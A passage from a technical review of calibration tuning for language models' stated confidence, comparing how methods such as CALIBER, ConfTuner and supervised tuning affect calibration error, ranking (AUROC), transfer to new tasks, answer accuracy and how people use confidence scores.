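| Confidence after the answer, success rate (COREA-lite) | 7.9%, 0.793 | 3.9%, 0.787 |
| Confidence after the answer, mixed target (DCPO-lite) | 5.9%, 0.780 | 2.7%, 0.811 |
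| Confidence before the reasoning, success rate (CoCA-lite) | 7.0%, 0.681 | 2.3%, 0.508 |
| Both confidences (CALIBER) | 2.8%, 0.806 | 2.2%, 0.797 |

CoCA-lite on the 30B model is a real example of Forecaster A. Its ECE of 2.3% is the second best in the column, but its ranking is hardly better than chance. This is the clearest case here of a calibration reward producing good ECE while AUROC falls. In every other row with a calibration reward, both measures improved by a wide margin. The trade-off between ECE and AUROC that Finlay and colleagues describe at 30B is between CALIBER, RLCR and DCPO-lite, which differ by less than one percentage point in ECE and about 0.01 in AUROC.

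The training algorithm can explain why CoCA-lite collapsed. The algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When all the answers share one confidence target and the model gives them similar confidences, their calibration rewards are almost equal, so differences in the other rewards outweigh differences in the calibration rewards. CALIBER's early confidence collapsed to a handful of values for the same reason, until the researchers first trained it by itself for 400 steps on the 7B model and 100 on the 30B one. Asking for confidence before the answer doesn't cause a collapse by itself, since EliCal also does this, with ordinary supervised training, and ranks well.

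Even with this preparation, the 30B model's early confidence was only slightly higher on problems it went on to solve (0.936 on average) than on those it got wrong (0.912). After the answer, the averages were 0.868 and 0.646.

COREA-lite ranks about as well as RLCR even though it uses shared targets, doing better at 7B and slightly worse at 30B. This fits the simulation, in which a score that is the same for every answer to a question still has a high AUROC over the whole benchmark. When CALIBER's two targets were swapped, so that the confidence after the answer was trained on the success rate, AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.790 at 7B and from 0.797 to 0.739 at 30B. The swap seems to do some harm, but the 30B comparison may also reflect a different training schedule, since the swapped version spent most of its steps on the first stage.

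The second row of the table shows that rewarding right answers alone brought AUROC down almost to chance and did not improve calibration. This drop is not inevitable, since AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.732 in Wang and colleagues' version of this training. But if a model gets worse at ranking answers during reinforcement learning, the cause may be the reward for right answers rather than the reward for calibration.

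### Calibrating the targets and nothing else

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Steyvers and colleagues ran a much more controlled test with GPT-4.1-mini. They trained the model to state the raw agreement among samples, without first converting it into observed accuracy. The model and the source of the targets stayed the same, so any difference should come from calibrating the targets.

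| Training and test questions | ECE, raw → calibrated | AUROC, raw → calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.31 → 0.05 | 0.65 → 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 → 0.04 | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Trained on all three, tested on MMLU-Pro | 0.31 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
| Trained on all three, tested on GSM8K | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| Trained on all three, tested on TriviaQA | 0.25 → 0.08 | 0.87 → 0.86 |

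Calibrating the targets changed ECE by −0.27 overall and AUROC by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.01). We should expect AUROC to change little because, within a dataset, higher agreement generally goes with higher accuracy, so the conversion changes the targets' values but mostly keeps their order. A model that learns the new targets as accurately as the old ones will rank its answers the same way.

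AUROC was slightly lower in five of the six rows, so a small drop is possible, but the interval rules out a large one. The main limits are that the test covered a single model and that the researchers don't say whether the tuning service used LoRA. The test also used supervised training on targets that already contain a ranking, so it provides no evidence about reinforcement learning, where the model has to find the right values itself.

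Other supervised results also show that calibration and ranking can improve together. ConfTuner's LoRA adapters raised AUROC in all 15 tests, Kapoor and colleagues' adapters ranked answers better than prompting did, and Steyvers and colleagues' tuned models ranked them better than the untrained models did. A 2026 comparison of training methods found that supervised tuning raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO (the algorithm that RLCR and CALIBER use) made confidence less reliable. If the DPO and GRPO runs rewarded good answers but not calibrated confidence, they resemble the second row of the CALIBER table.

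### When ranking survives

Using LoRA doesn't explain whether AUROC rose or fell. ConfTuner and SECL, which distils P(True) into stated confidence, both applied LoRA to the query and value matrices, yet ConfTuner improved the ranking and SECL mostly made it worse. Results are just as mixed in the studies that don't mention LoRA.

The content of the targets explains more. Ranking improved when wrong answers had clearly lower targets than right ones and the training data included enough wrong answers to learn from. SECL's clipped targets made that difference less clear, and Cacioli's self-agreement training of Gemma 3 4B improved ranking only once the data included low targets.

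With reinforcement learning, the result also depends on whether the model tries a range of confidences and whether the reward differs between answers to the same question. CoCA-lite met neither condition. Supervised training avoids the first problem because the data includes low confidences from the start.

Most of the large gains are over stated confidence, which often has an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.65 before training. When the starting signal is already strong, as it was in Xiao and colleagues' study of database queries, training has less room to improve the ranking and can weaken it more.

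A strictly increasing correction to a model's confidences can reduce ECE but cannot change AUROC, so it makes sense to choose between training runs by AUROC and correct the confidences afterwards. Senoglu and colleagues chose their settings by AUROC, from among those with the highest accuracy, but report no correction afterwards, which may be why their best AUROC came with an ECE of 18.4%.

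## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Correcting a model's confidences after training requires graded answers from the same task, and users often ask questions from tasks that have none. If calibration tuning teaches a general skill of judging answers, the gains in calibration and ranking should both carry over to those tasks. One or both gains could be lost if it mostly teaches which kinds of training question the model gets wrong.

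### New subjects, formats and unanswerable questions

Kapoor and colleagues used a small classifier to estimate which subjects their training data covered. The data had far more science and humanities questions than MMLU, the held-out test set, and almost none from social sciences such as economics or government. The tuned models still did about as well on social science as on the other subjects. This is a mild test, since all the MMLU questions come from exams and look much alike.

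Carrying over to a new question format is harder. Kapoor and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, and also did the reverse. In both cases, the LoRA + Prompt models did almost as well as models trained on the test format. Going from multiple choice to open-ended answers was harder, and the frozen-model probe failed at it. The adapters trained on multiple choice beat a probe trained on open-ended answers, which suggests that the adapters had learned something less tied to the format.

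Li and colleagues tested a smaller change by training ConfTuner on numbers and then asking for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. With tuning, average AUROC over their five datasets rose from 0.572 to 0.651 for Llama, from 0.552 to 0.629 for Qwen and from 0.519 to 0.664 for Ministral. The tuned models did slightly better with numbers (between 0.674 and 0.686), as expected from a finer scale. Because the words don't correspond to exact probabilities, this test covers only ranking.

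A model that can estimate its own reliability in general should have low confidence in any answer it gives to a question with no known answer. On SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, Kapoor and colleagues found that tuned models gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than untuned P(True) did. The tuned models' confidence on the answerable questions was calibrated, so they had not simply become less confident about everything.

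### Programming problems

Kapoor and colleagues used 62 easy programming problems as a test far from the training data, which contained no code. Each model wrote a Python solution to each problem, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test case. The table gives the result for untuned P(True) first, then for LoRA + Prompt. The ECE figures include temperature scaling, fitted on held-out examples from the original, code-free data.

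| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% → 46.4% | 0.569 → 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% → 21.4% | 0.662 → 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% → 56.1% | 0.471 → 0.702 |

AUROC rose for all three models, while ECE improved for one and got worse for two. The sample is too small to conclude that ranking carries over and calibration doesn't. LLaMA-2's accuracy of 3.2% on 62 problems means that it solved two of them. Moving one of those two from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.5, so LLaMA-2's AUROC of 0.800 is weak evidence. A standard approximation puts its standard error at about 0.19, compared with 0.06 for Mistral 7B and 0.09 for the Instruct version. The two Mistral results are better evidence that some ranking ability carried over.

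The ECE column is also less informative than it looks. If the tuned models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was nearly the same, about 50% for LLaMA-2 and 49% for Mistral 7B. In that case, Mistral's ECE is less than half of LLaMA-2's almost entirely because Mistral solved more problems.

### Medicine, law and common misconceptions

In a larger test, Steyvers and colleagues trained on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together, then tested on three datasets not used in training: TruthfulQA, medical cases from MetaMedQA, and legal questions from LegalBench. The accuracy figures are for the untuned model.

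| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 81% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 69% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 58% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 80% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 56% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

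Across the new datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC changed by +0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and its ECE by −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.00), compared with +0.17 and −0.57 on familiar datasets. Ranking improved on all three new datasets, but the overall gain was less than a third as large as on familiar ones. The calibration gain nearly disappeared because calibration got worse on TruthfulQA.

The choice of training questions probably explains why tuning made the models underconfident on TruthfulQA. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the easier questions, and GPT-4.1-mini got only 21% to 49% of the rest right. A model trained on such questions learns to state low confidence. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 80%, so the high confidence stated before tuning was nearly justified, and the confidence stated afterwards was too low. Llama's figures are almost proof of this underconfidence.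 Its accuracy after tuning was 82% and its ECE was 0.18, so overconfidence alone could produce that error only if Llama stated 100% every time, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 instead of the 0.67 observed.

The researchers also trained each of the two models on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other two, which gives 12 combinations. ECE fell in all 12 and AUROC rose in 10. This is weak evidence that calibration carries over more reliably than ranking, because the test sets were all hard and both models started out very overconfident, so any training that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE. The AUROC gains were mostly small. Training on MMLU-Pro itself raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on that dataset by 0.16, whereas training on GSM8K raised it by 0.10 and training on TriviaQA by 0.02.

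### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

A general calibration skill should also work when a model is asked about its confidence in a different way. Steyvers and colleagues showed models two questions, asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly, and then had them answer both. In training, the correct choice was the question on which the model's ten sampled answers agreed more. A model that can give each answer a sensible confidence score should be able to make this choice, and learning to make it should make the scoring easier.

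On the three unfamiliar datasets, neither kind of training improved performance on the other task. Training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons changed the AUROC of its ratings by −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) and did not change their ECE. Training it on ratings changed its agreement with the sample-based choice by −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01) and did not make it better at picking the question it would answer correctly.

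Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. The two tasks also differ in timing, since the model rates an answer after writing it but compares two questions before answering either. These tests changed the datasets as well as the task. On the datasets used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings ranked answers slightly better after comparison training, with AUROC gains of 0.02 to 0.08, but Llama's ratings mostly ranked them worse.

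Training on both tasks together improved ratings for both models but comparisons only for GPT-4.1-mini. Compared with training on ratings alone, it raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on the new datasets by 0.03 and lowered ECE by 0.04, and Llama's ratings improved by about as much. On comparisons, agreement with the sample-based choice rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for GPT-4.1-mini but fell from 0.69 to 0.66 for Llama. A model that trains on both tasks also sees more examples, so the gains may not come entirely from the variety of tasks.

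### Mathematics against general knowledge

ConfTuner's main results come from training on HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the maths problems in GSM8K instead. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

| Test set | Untuned | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 48.0%, 0.688 | 4.1%, 0.738 | 23.1%, 0.655 |
| GSM8K | 19.0%, 0.503 | 12.8%, 0.701 | 7.5%, 0.704 |
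| TriviaQA | 19.0%, 0.602 | 3.9%, 0.682 | 10.0%, 0.598 |
| StrategyQA | 14.7%, 0.625 | 13.9%, 0.675 | 10.8%, 0.683 |
| TruthfulQA | 37.7%, 0.543 | 19.6%, 0.574 | 22.6%, 0.582 |

Training on maths lowered ECE on all five datasets, but it also lowered AUROC on HotpotQA and, very slightly, on TriviaQA. Training on HotpotQA improved ranking on maths almost as much as training on maths did, while training on maths did not improve ranking on trivia.

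Llama answers about 80% of GSM8K questions correctly, but only about a third of HotpotQA questions. A model that has learned how confident to be on GSM8K will be too confident on HotpotQA, which fits the ECE of 23.1% there.

### Judging another model's answers

Kadavath and colleagues suggested that models are best at evaluating their own answers. If so, a model should do worse at judging answers from a different model. Kapoor and colleagues found the opposite in one case, where Mistral 7B, after training on LLaMA-2 7B's graded answers, ranked those answers better than LLaMA-2 itself did. They conclude that the adapters probably learn something that isn't specific to one model. But Mistral is also the stronger model, so it may have ranked the answers better because it can answer more of the questions correctly.

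Li and colleagues applied the same idea to a model whose weights are not public. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to state a confidence for each of GPT-4o's answers and compared these confidences with GPT-4o's own. Average ECE over the five datasets fell from 16.4% to 9.7%, mostly because of HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, but about three quarters of the gain came from StrategyQA (0.524 to 0.649). On the other four datasets the gain was less than 0.02. The Llama model therefore mainly corrected GPT-4o's overconfidence and was only slightly better than GPT-4o at spotting GPT-4o's mistakes.

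Both judges were trained on graded answers from the model they judged. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a separate "companion" is trained on one version of a model and then judges versions from other stages of training. AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 9.2% and 11.9%. The companion also improved both measures for models trained with DCPO, but less consistently for later models trained with RLCR, probably because RLCR changes internal representations more.

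### Reasoning models and long answers

Most transfer tests from 2026 use reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so they are better evidence about calibration training in general than about LoRA. Finlay and colleagues trained on maths problems and tested CALIBER on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong. The accuracy figures are for the trained model.

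| Model and test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 41.9% → 9.3% | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 27.6% → 8.2% | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 72.0% → 29.6% | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 24.8% → 2.5% | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 29.8% → 11.1% | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 88.7% → 39.9% | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Both measures improved everywhere except the 7B model's ranking on GPQA, which stayed the same. These are the best transfer results of any method here, achieved with training on maths alone. However, ECE on SimpleQA is still more than ten times the 2% to 3% that CALIBER reached on new maths problems.

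The targets also affected calibration more than ranking. When Finlay and colleagues swapped CALIBER's two targets, ECE rose by 3 to 23 percentage points across all three datasets and both models. AUROC rose in some cases and fell in others, by 0.03 or less.

Wang and colleagues had less success with supervised training. They too trained on maths, then tested Qwen3 8B on eight other benchmarks, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension. On these benchmarks, CalibSFT alone cut ECE from 46.9% to 25.5% but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. It had raised AUROC on maths. Adding reinforcement learning after CalibSFT raised AUROC on the eight benchmarks to between 0.712 and 0.739 for four of the five methods, and to 0.630 for C3RL.

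Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited generalisation of supervised training. That can't fully explain it, because ConfTuner and Steyvers and colleagues' models improved ranking on new datasets with supervised training. The drop seems more specific to supervised training on maths alone. ConfTuner's ranking of HotpotQA answers fell after training on GSM8K, and so did GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of TriviaQA answers (0.75 to 0.71). The signs that a calculation has gone wrong may not help much in recognising a misremembered fact. Consistent with this, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its probes carried over between datasets that call for similar reasoning, but gave inconsistent results between factual recall, logic and maths.

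Other results are mixed. *RL-ARC* (2026) trained on arithmetic and reports better calibration than earlier methods on complex reasoning and factual questions. *EpiCaR* (2026) trained on competition maths and tested on GSM8K, where AUROC stayed level or improved but some versions had a high ECE. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), models were trained on free-form answers to one trivia dataset, PopQA, and tested on another, TriviaQA. Even after the researchers tuned its main setting, a calibration fine-tuning method designed for multiple choice had an average error of 0.111, worse than the untuned models' 0.085. The paper's own method reached 0.067.

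A long answer can mix true and false claims, so a single confidence score can't describe all of it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model write a confidence for each claim. Its training method takes one of the model's outputs, corrects the confidences that don't match the claims' grades, and uses DPO to make the corrected version more likely. Both versions contain the same claims, so the model learns to adjust its confidences rather than what it writes about. Kapoor and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all attach a single number to a whole answer, so their results don't show whether a model tuned that way could rate its claims individually.

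### What happens when accuracy changes

AUROC measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right. Calibration does depend on that share, so it can change on a new task even if the ranking doesn't.

Take Forecaster B from the opening example, who is perfectly calibrated on a task with 60% accuracy. B gives 0.9 to three quarters of the right answers and to one eighth of the wrong ones, and 0.3 to the rest. Suppose B treats right and wrong answers the same way on a harder task, where only 20 of 100 answers are right:

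| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 70 | 6.7% |

AUROC is still 0.8125. ECE has gone from zero to 25%, because B's average confidence fell only from 60% to 45% while accuracy fell to 20%. In general, if accuracy changes from $a$ to $a'$ and nothing else does, an answer with calibrated confidence $p$ on the old task has a chance $p'$ of being right on the new one, where

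$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

For B the last factor is 1/6, which turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.067.

CoCA-lite, the 30B model whose confidence had collapsed to nearly a single value, is an extreme case. Finlay and colleagues' figures imply that its average confidence was about 80% on every dataset, whether it got 83% of the answers right (maths), 61% (GPQA), 62% (TriviaQA) or 5% (SimpleQA). Its ECE on those datasets was 2%, 19%, 18% and 76%, roughly the gap between 80% and its accuracy on each. Models whose confidence hasn't collapsed do lower it on harder tasks, but not enough. After RLCR training, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths benchmarks, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. With CALIBER, the 7B model's average confidence on SimpleQA was about 35%, far lower than on maths but still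 seven times its accuracy.

On new tasks, calibration often worsens more readily than ranking when the tuned model is compared with its own results on familiar questions. A change in accuracy explains the calibration failures on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA well, and those on code too, as far as 62 problems can show. Compared with the untuned model, the pattern is closer to the reverse. Untuned models are usually so overconfident that any training that lowers their confidence reduces ECE, even when it teaches them nothing about the new task. ConfTuner trained on maths and CalibSFT both reduced ECE on factual questions but made the ranking worse. The exceptions are new tasks that are much easier than the training data, as TruthfulQA was.

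Besides the change in accuracy, ranking also weakened in most of these tests. For example, RLCR's AUROC was 0.824 on maths but 0.694 on Wang and colleagues' other benchmarks. A change in accuracy alone would have left AUROC the same.

The two kinds of failure differ in how easy they are to repair. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) moved a judge of Olmo 3 7B's answers from TriviaQA to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The judge's ECE on BioASQ was 18.1%, and a correction applied afterwards lowered it to 3.5% and left AUROC at 0.869. When only accuracy has changed, the only new number needed in the formula above is the accuracy on the new task. Grading 50 answers from that task estimates its accuracy to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to detect a shift as large as the one on SimpleQA.

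## Effects on answers and on users

Calibration tuning can change a model's answers as well as its confidence in them. Kapoor and colleagues avoided this by using the adapter only to judge answers, so accuracy could not change.

Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that both answers and judges its answers, without switching weights. Methods that train stated confidence usually work this way already. In these methods, the adapter is on while the model writes its answer, so it can make the answer better or worse.

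### Accuracy after tuning

ConfTuner's main loss applies only to the confidence token, but this doesn't protect the answer. The adapter changes the activations at every position in the text, and those activations determine the next word of the answer as well as the confidence that follows. Li and colleagues report accuracy before and after tuning:

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
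|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.2% → 33.2% | 29.0% → 28.6% | 31.6% → 30.4% |
| GSM8K | 79.7% → 78.5% | 86.8% → 86.2% | 69.8% → 70.8% |
| TriviaQA | 74.4% → 72.0% | 55.6% → 55.2% | 62.7% → 60.3% |
| StrategyQA | 71.1% → 66.8% | 70.8% → 67.6% | 67.7% → 62.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 37.3% → 37.0% | 41.5% → 42.8% | 37.8% → 43.2% |

Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 cases, and the average change over all 15 was a drop of 1.2 points. Many of the individual changes could be due to chance, since GSM8K and TriviaQA had only 1,000 test questions each. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, the chance of 12 or more falls would be about 2%. The cases aren't independent, because each model was tuned once and tested five times, so this is only moderate evidence of a general loss. The drop on StrategyQA is more convincing because it was at least 3 points for all three models.

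Llama lost the most accuracy on average (2.3 points), even though it was the only model trained with the extra term meant to keep it close to the original model. There are no accuracy figures for Llama trained without that term, so the term may have prevented a larger loss.

LACIE, which trains whole responses to suit a listener, lowered accuracy far more when Li and colleagues used it to train Llama, from 36.2% to 18.5% on HotpotQA and from 74.4% to 53.6% on TriviaQA. LACIE made Mistral 7B abstain much more often in its original tests, and more abstentions may explain part of the drop on Llama too.

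Steyvers and colleagues found no reliable change in GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy (+0.01, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.03). They expected this because they trained the model to repeat its own most common answers, which gave it no new facts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports stable accuracy (34.5% before confidence training and 35.8% after), while ECE fell from 38.3% to 4.9%. Both results are evidence about confidence training in general rather than about LoRA.

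Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, 83% of answers stayed the same in the patching test, so this figure doesn't measure how many answers the fine-tuning itself changed.

### When tuning changes the reasoning

Training on confidence can also improve answers. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used LoRA to train two small models on GSM8K. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and used the share that were right as the target confidence. The loss covered only the confidence, which the model wrote after its reasoning and answer. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

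| Test set | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 227 → 289 | 20.7% → 5.7% | 0.506 → 0.813 |
| MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 417 → 559 | 47.3% → 17.8% | 0.496 → 0.630 |
| ARC Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 211 → 293 | 22.5% → 6.5% | 0.539 → 0.726 |

Qwen2.5 1.5B also became more accurate on all three test sets, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. On GSM8K, the tuned Llama model checked its work in 20% of responses, compared with under 1.5% before tuning. Its responses were longest when its confidence was lowest.

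It is unclear how a loss on the confidence alone produces self-checking. Hard problems need longer solutions, so the link between length and low confidence doesn't prove that doubt makes the model check. The target confidences do matter, though. When Jang and colleagues assigned them at random, accuracy on GSM8K was 2.1 points lower and responses were 49 tokens shorter than with the real targets. Random targets therefore removed about 80% of both the accuracy gain and the extra length. Part of the 15-point gain on MATH-500 may come from tidier formatting, because an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

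Accuracy depends heavily on when the model states its confidence. A confidence stated before reasoning becomes part of the text that the model reasons from. Models trained to answer this way were less accurate than the original model, and much less accurate when training included no penalty for drifting from it.

### Comparing rankings when the answers differ

If tuning changes a model's accuracy, it is hard to compare AUROC before and after tuning, because the two values are calculated from different sets of right and wrong answers. How the change in accuracy affects AUROC depends on which answers switch between right and wrong.

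Forecaster B from the opening example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose tuning leaves B's confidence on every question unchanged, and only the correctness of ten low-confidence answers changes:

| | Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.3 | Wrong at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.3 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Ten right answers become wrong | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.90 |
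| Ten wrong answers become right | 45 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 70% | 0.74 |

AUROC rises when the model gets worse at questions it was already unsure about, and falls when it gets better at them. On StrategyQA, ConfTuner raised Llama's AUROC by 0.05 while accuracy fell by 4.4 points, so newly wrong answers could account for much of that gain. They are unlikely to explain Ministral's gain on HotpotQA, where AUROC rose by 0.27 and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

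ECE has a similar problem, because it can fall when answers improve as well as when confidence drops. If Llama 3.2 3B was overconfident throughout on MATH-500, its average confidence fell by about 14 points while its accuracy rose by 15, so better answers account for about half of the fall in ECE.

The comparison would be cleaner if the original and tuned models both rated the same set of answers. Using a separate adapter as the judge makes this happen automatically.

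### Uses that need ranking and uses that need calibration

Li and colleagues tested routing, in which a cheap model passes its least certain answers to a stronger one. They sent 100 to 400 of Llama's lowest-confidence answers to GPT-4o for revision. Selecting answers by ConfTuner's confidence instead of the untuned model's raised final accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and up to 5.5% on TruthfulQA, with the same number of revisions.

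Selecting the 100 lowest-confidence answers depends only on how the answers are ranked, not on whether their confidences run from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.8 to 0.9. Temperature scaling of a single confidence score preserves that ranking, so it would not improve the selection. The comparison also leaves out untuned P(True), which had nearly the same average AUROC as ConfTuner on this model and might have provided some of the same benefit.

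A model can also learn when to delegate a question instead of answering it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to either answer or delegate. Although the training labels contained no confidence numbers, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty over the answer options more closely after training.

Self-correction depends more on the actual values. Li and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B to revise any answer with a confidence below 50% and keep the rest:

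| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 28.3% → 28.0% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| LACIE | 28.0% → 28.2% | 40.3% → 40.6% |
| SaySelf | 28.5% → 28.4% | 40.0% → 41.0% |
| ConfTuner | 28.3% → 29.3% | 40.9% → 42.5% |

ConfTuner gained the most, but only 1.0 and 1.6 points. Its remaining overconfidence probably limited the gain on HotpotQA. The tuned Qwen model's average confidence there was around 71%, so many of its wrong answers would have been above the 50% cut-off and never revised. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because revision helps when the new answer is more likely to be right than the old one, which could be true at 70% confidence or false at 20%.

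Calibrated values matter most when someone has to weigh the cost of an error. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, and a check costs $c$ and always catches the error. An unchecked answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, so it is worth checking when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $L$ = \$100, the cut-off is 0.95 if a check costs \$5 and 0.80 if it costs \$20. The table shows the total cost for 100 answers if a user applies this rule to the forecasters from the opening example. A gives every answer 0.6, B is calibrated and ranks well, and C ranks as well as B but exaggerates.

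| Cost of a check | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | \$500 | \$500 | \$750 |
| \$20 | \$2,000 | \$1,500 | \$1,500 |

When checks are cheap, C's exaggeration makes the user skip 50 checks worth making, because C gives 0.988 to answers that are right only 90% of the time. When checks cost \$20, the exaggeration does no harm, but A doesn't rank the answers, so the user checks them all. If the user could afford exactly 50 checks, B and C would again be equally useful.

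A user with enough graded answers can also find the right cut-off for C by checking how often answers with a confidence of 0.988 are right, which amounts to calibrating C afterwards. Someone seeing a confidence for the first time has no such record and has to rely on the number as stated.

### How people use the number

Kapoor and colleagues tested their tuned confidence scores on 181 people, with about 20 in each version of the study. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Most versions showed a confidence score beside the model's answer. The score came from an untuned prompt, calibration tuning or a random number generator.

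Participants who saw the tuned confidence agreed with the model more often when that confidence was high and less often when it was low. The untuned confidences clustered and gave little guidance, and participants mostly ignored the random ones. Displaying confidence helped the weakest performers most and had less effect on average accuracy.

Kapoor and colleagues call these results preliminary. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability even without a confidence score. The questions were hard for non-experts, and the largest difference in performance was between having the model's help and not having it. The tuned and untuned scores also differed in both ranking and calibration, so the study can't separate their effects. Some participants said they used cut-offs of 40%, 45% or 50%, which suggests that the scores' values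 mattered to them as well as their order.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, separated ranking from calibration with 200 participants. An AI guessed which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence, and participants judged whether it was right. The dot counts were actually equal, so the confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition. The table shows how often participants judged it correctly:

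| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19%. Li and Steyvers model this learning as a linear adjustment to the log-odds of the stated confidence, the same form as Platt scaling, so people were learning to recalibrate the AI in their heads. They had much more trouble when the ranking was reversed, with the AI tending to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. In that condition 44% of participants never learned to do well, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions.

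This suggests that ranking matters more than calibration for people who use a model often and find out when it is wrong. But the experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants got immediate feedback 50 times, and the confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (implied AUROC above 0.99). Most tuned language models have an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.9, and their users often never learn whether an answer was right.

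Better calibration may also have little effect on what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed rain forecasts to 150 people and loan repayment predictions to 175. The predictions came from small neural networks, not language models. Calibration did not change how much people trusted the predictions or how closely their decisions followed them.

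But these networks were already fairly well calibrated. Calibration cut their ECE from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans, whereas language models' stated confidence is often off by 30 points or more. Also, only 30 to 35 people saw each version of the forecasts, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Nizri and colleagues adjusted calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive them, and people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely. For example, if people treat a reported 90% as 80%, the system reports 90% when the true chance is 80%, so the displayed number is deliberately miscalibrated. The study didn't measure whether people made better decisions, so it doesn't show that the adjustment is worth making.

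Other aids may help people catch errors better than a single confidence score. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often overall, while showing it for the whole output made them less sure of their own final answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best kind of support depended on the task. On logic problems from a law school admission test, explanations written by a language model led to higher accuracy and better recovery from errors than support based on probabilities.

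## Compute, labels and running costs

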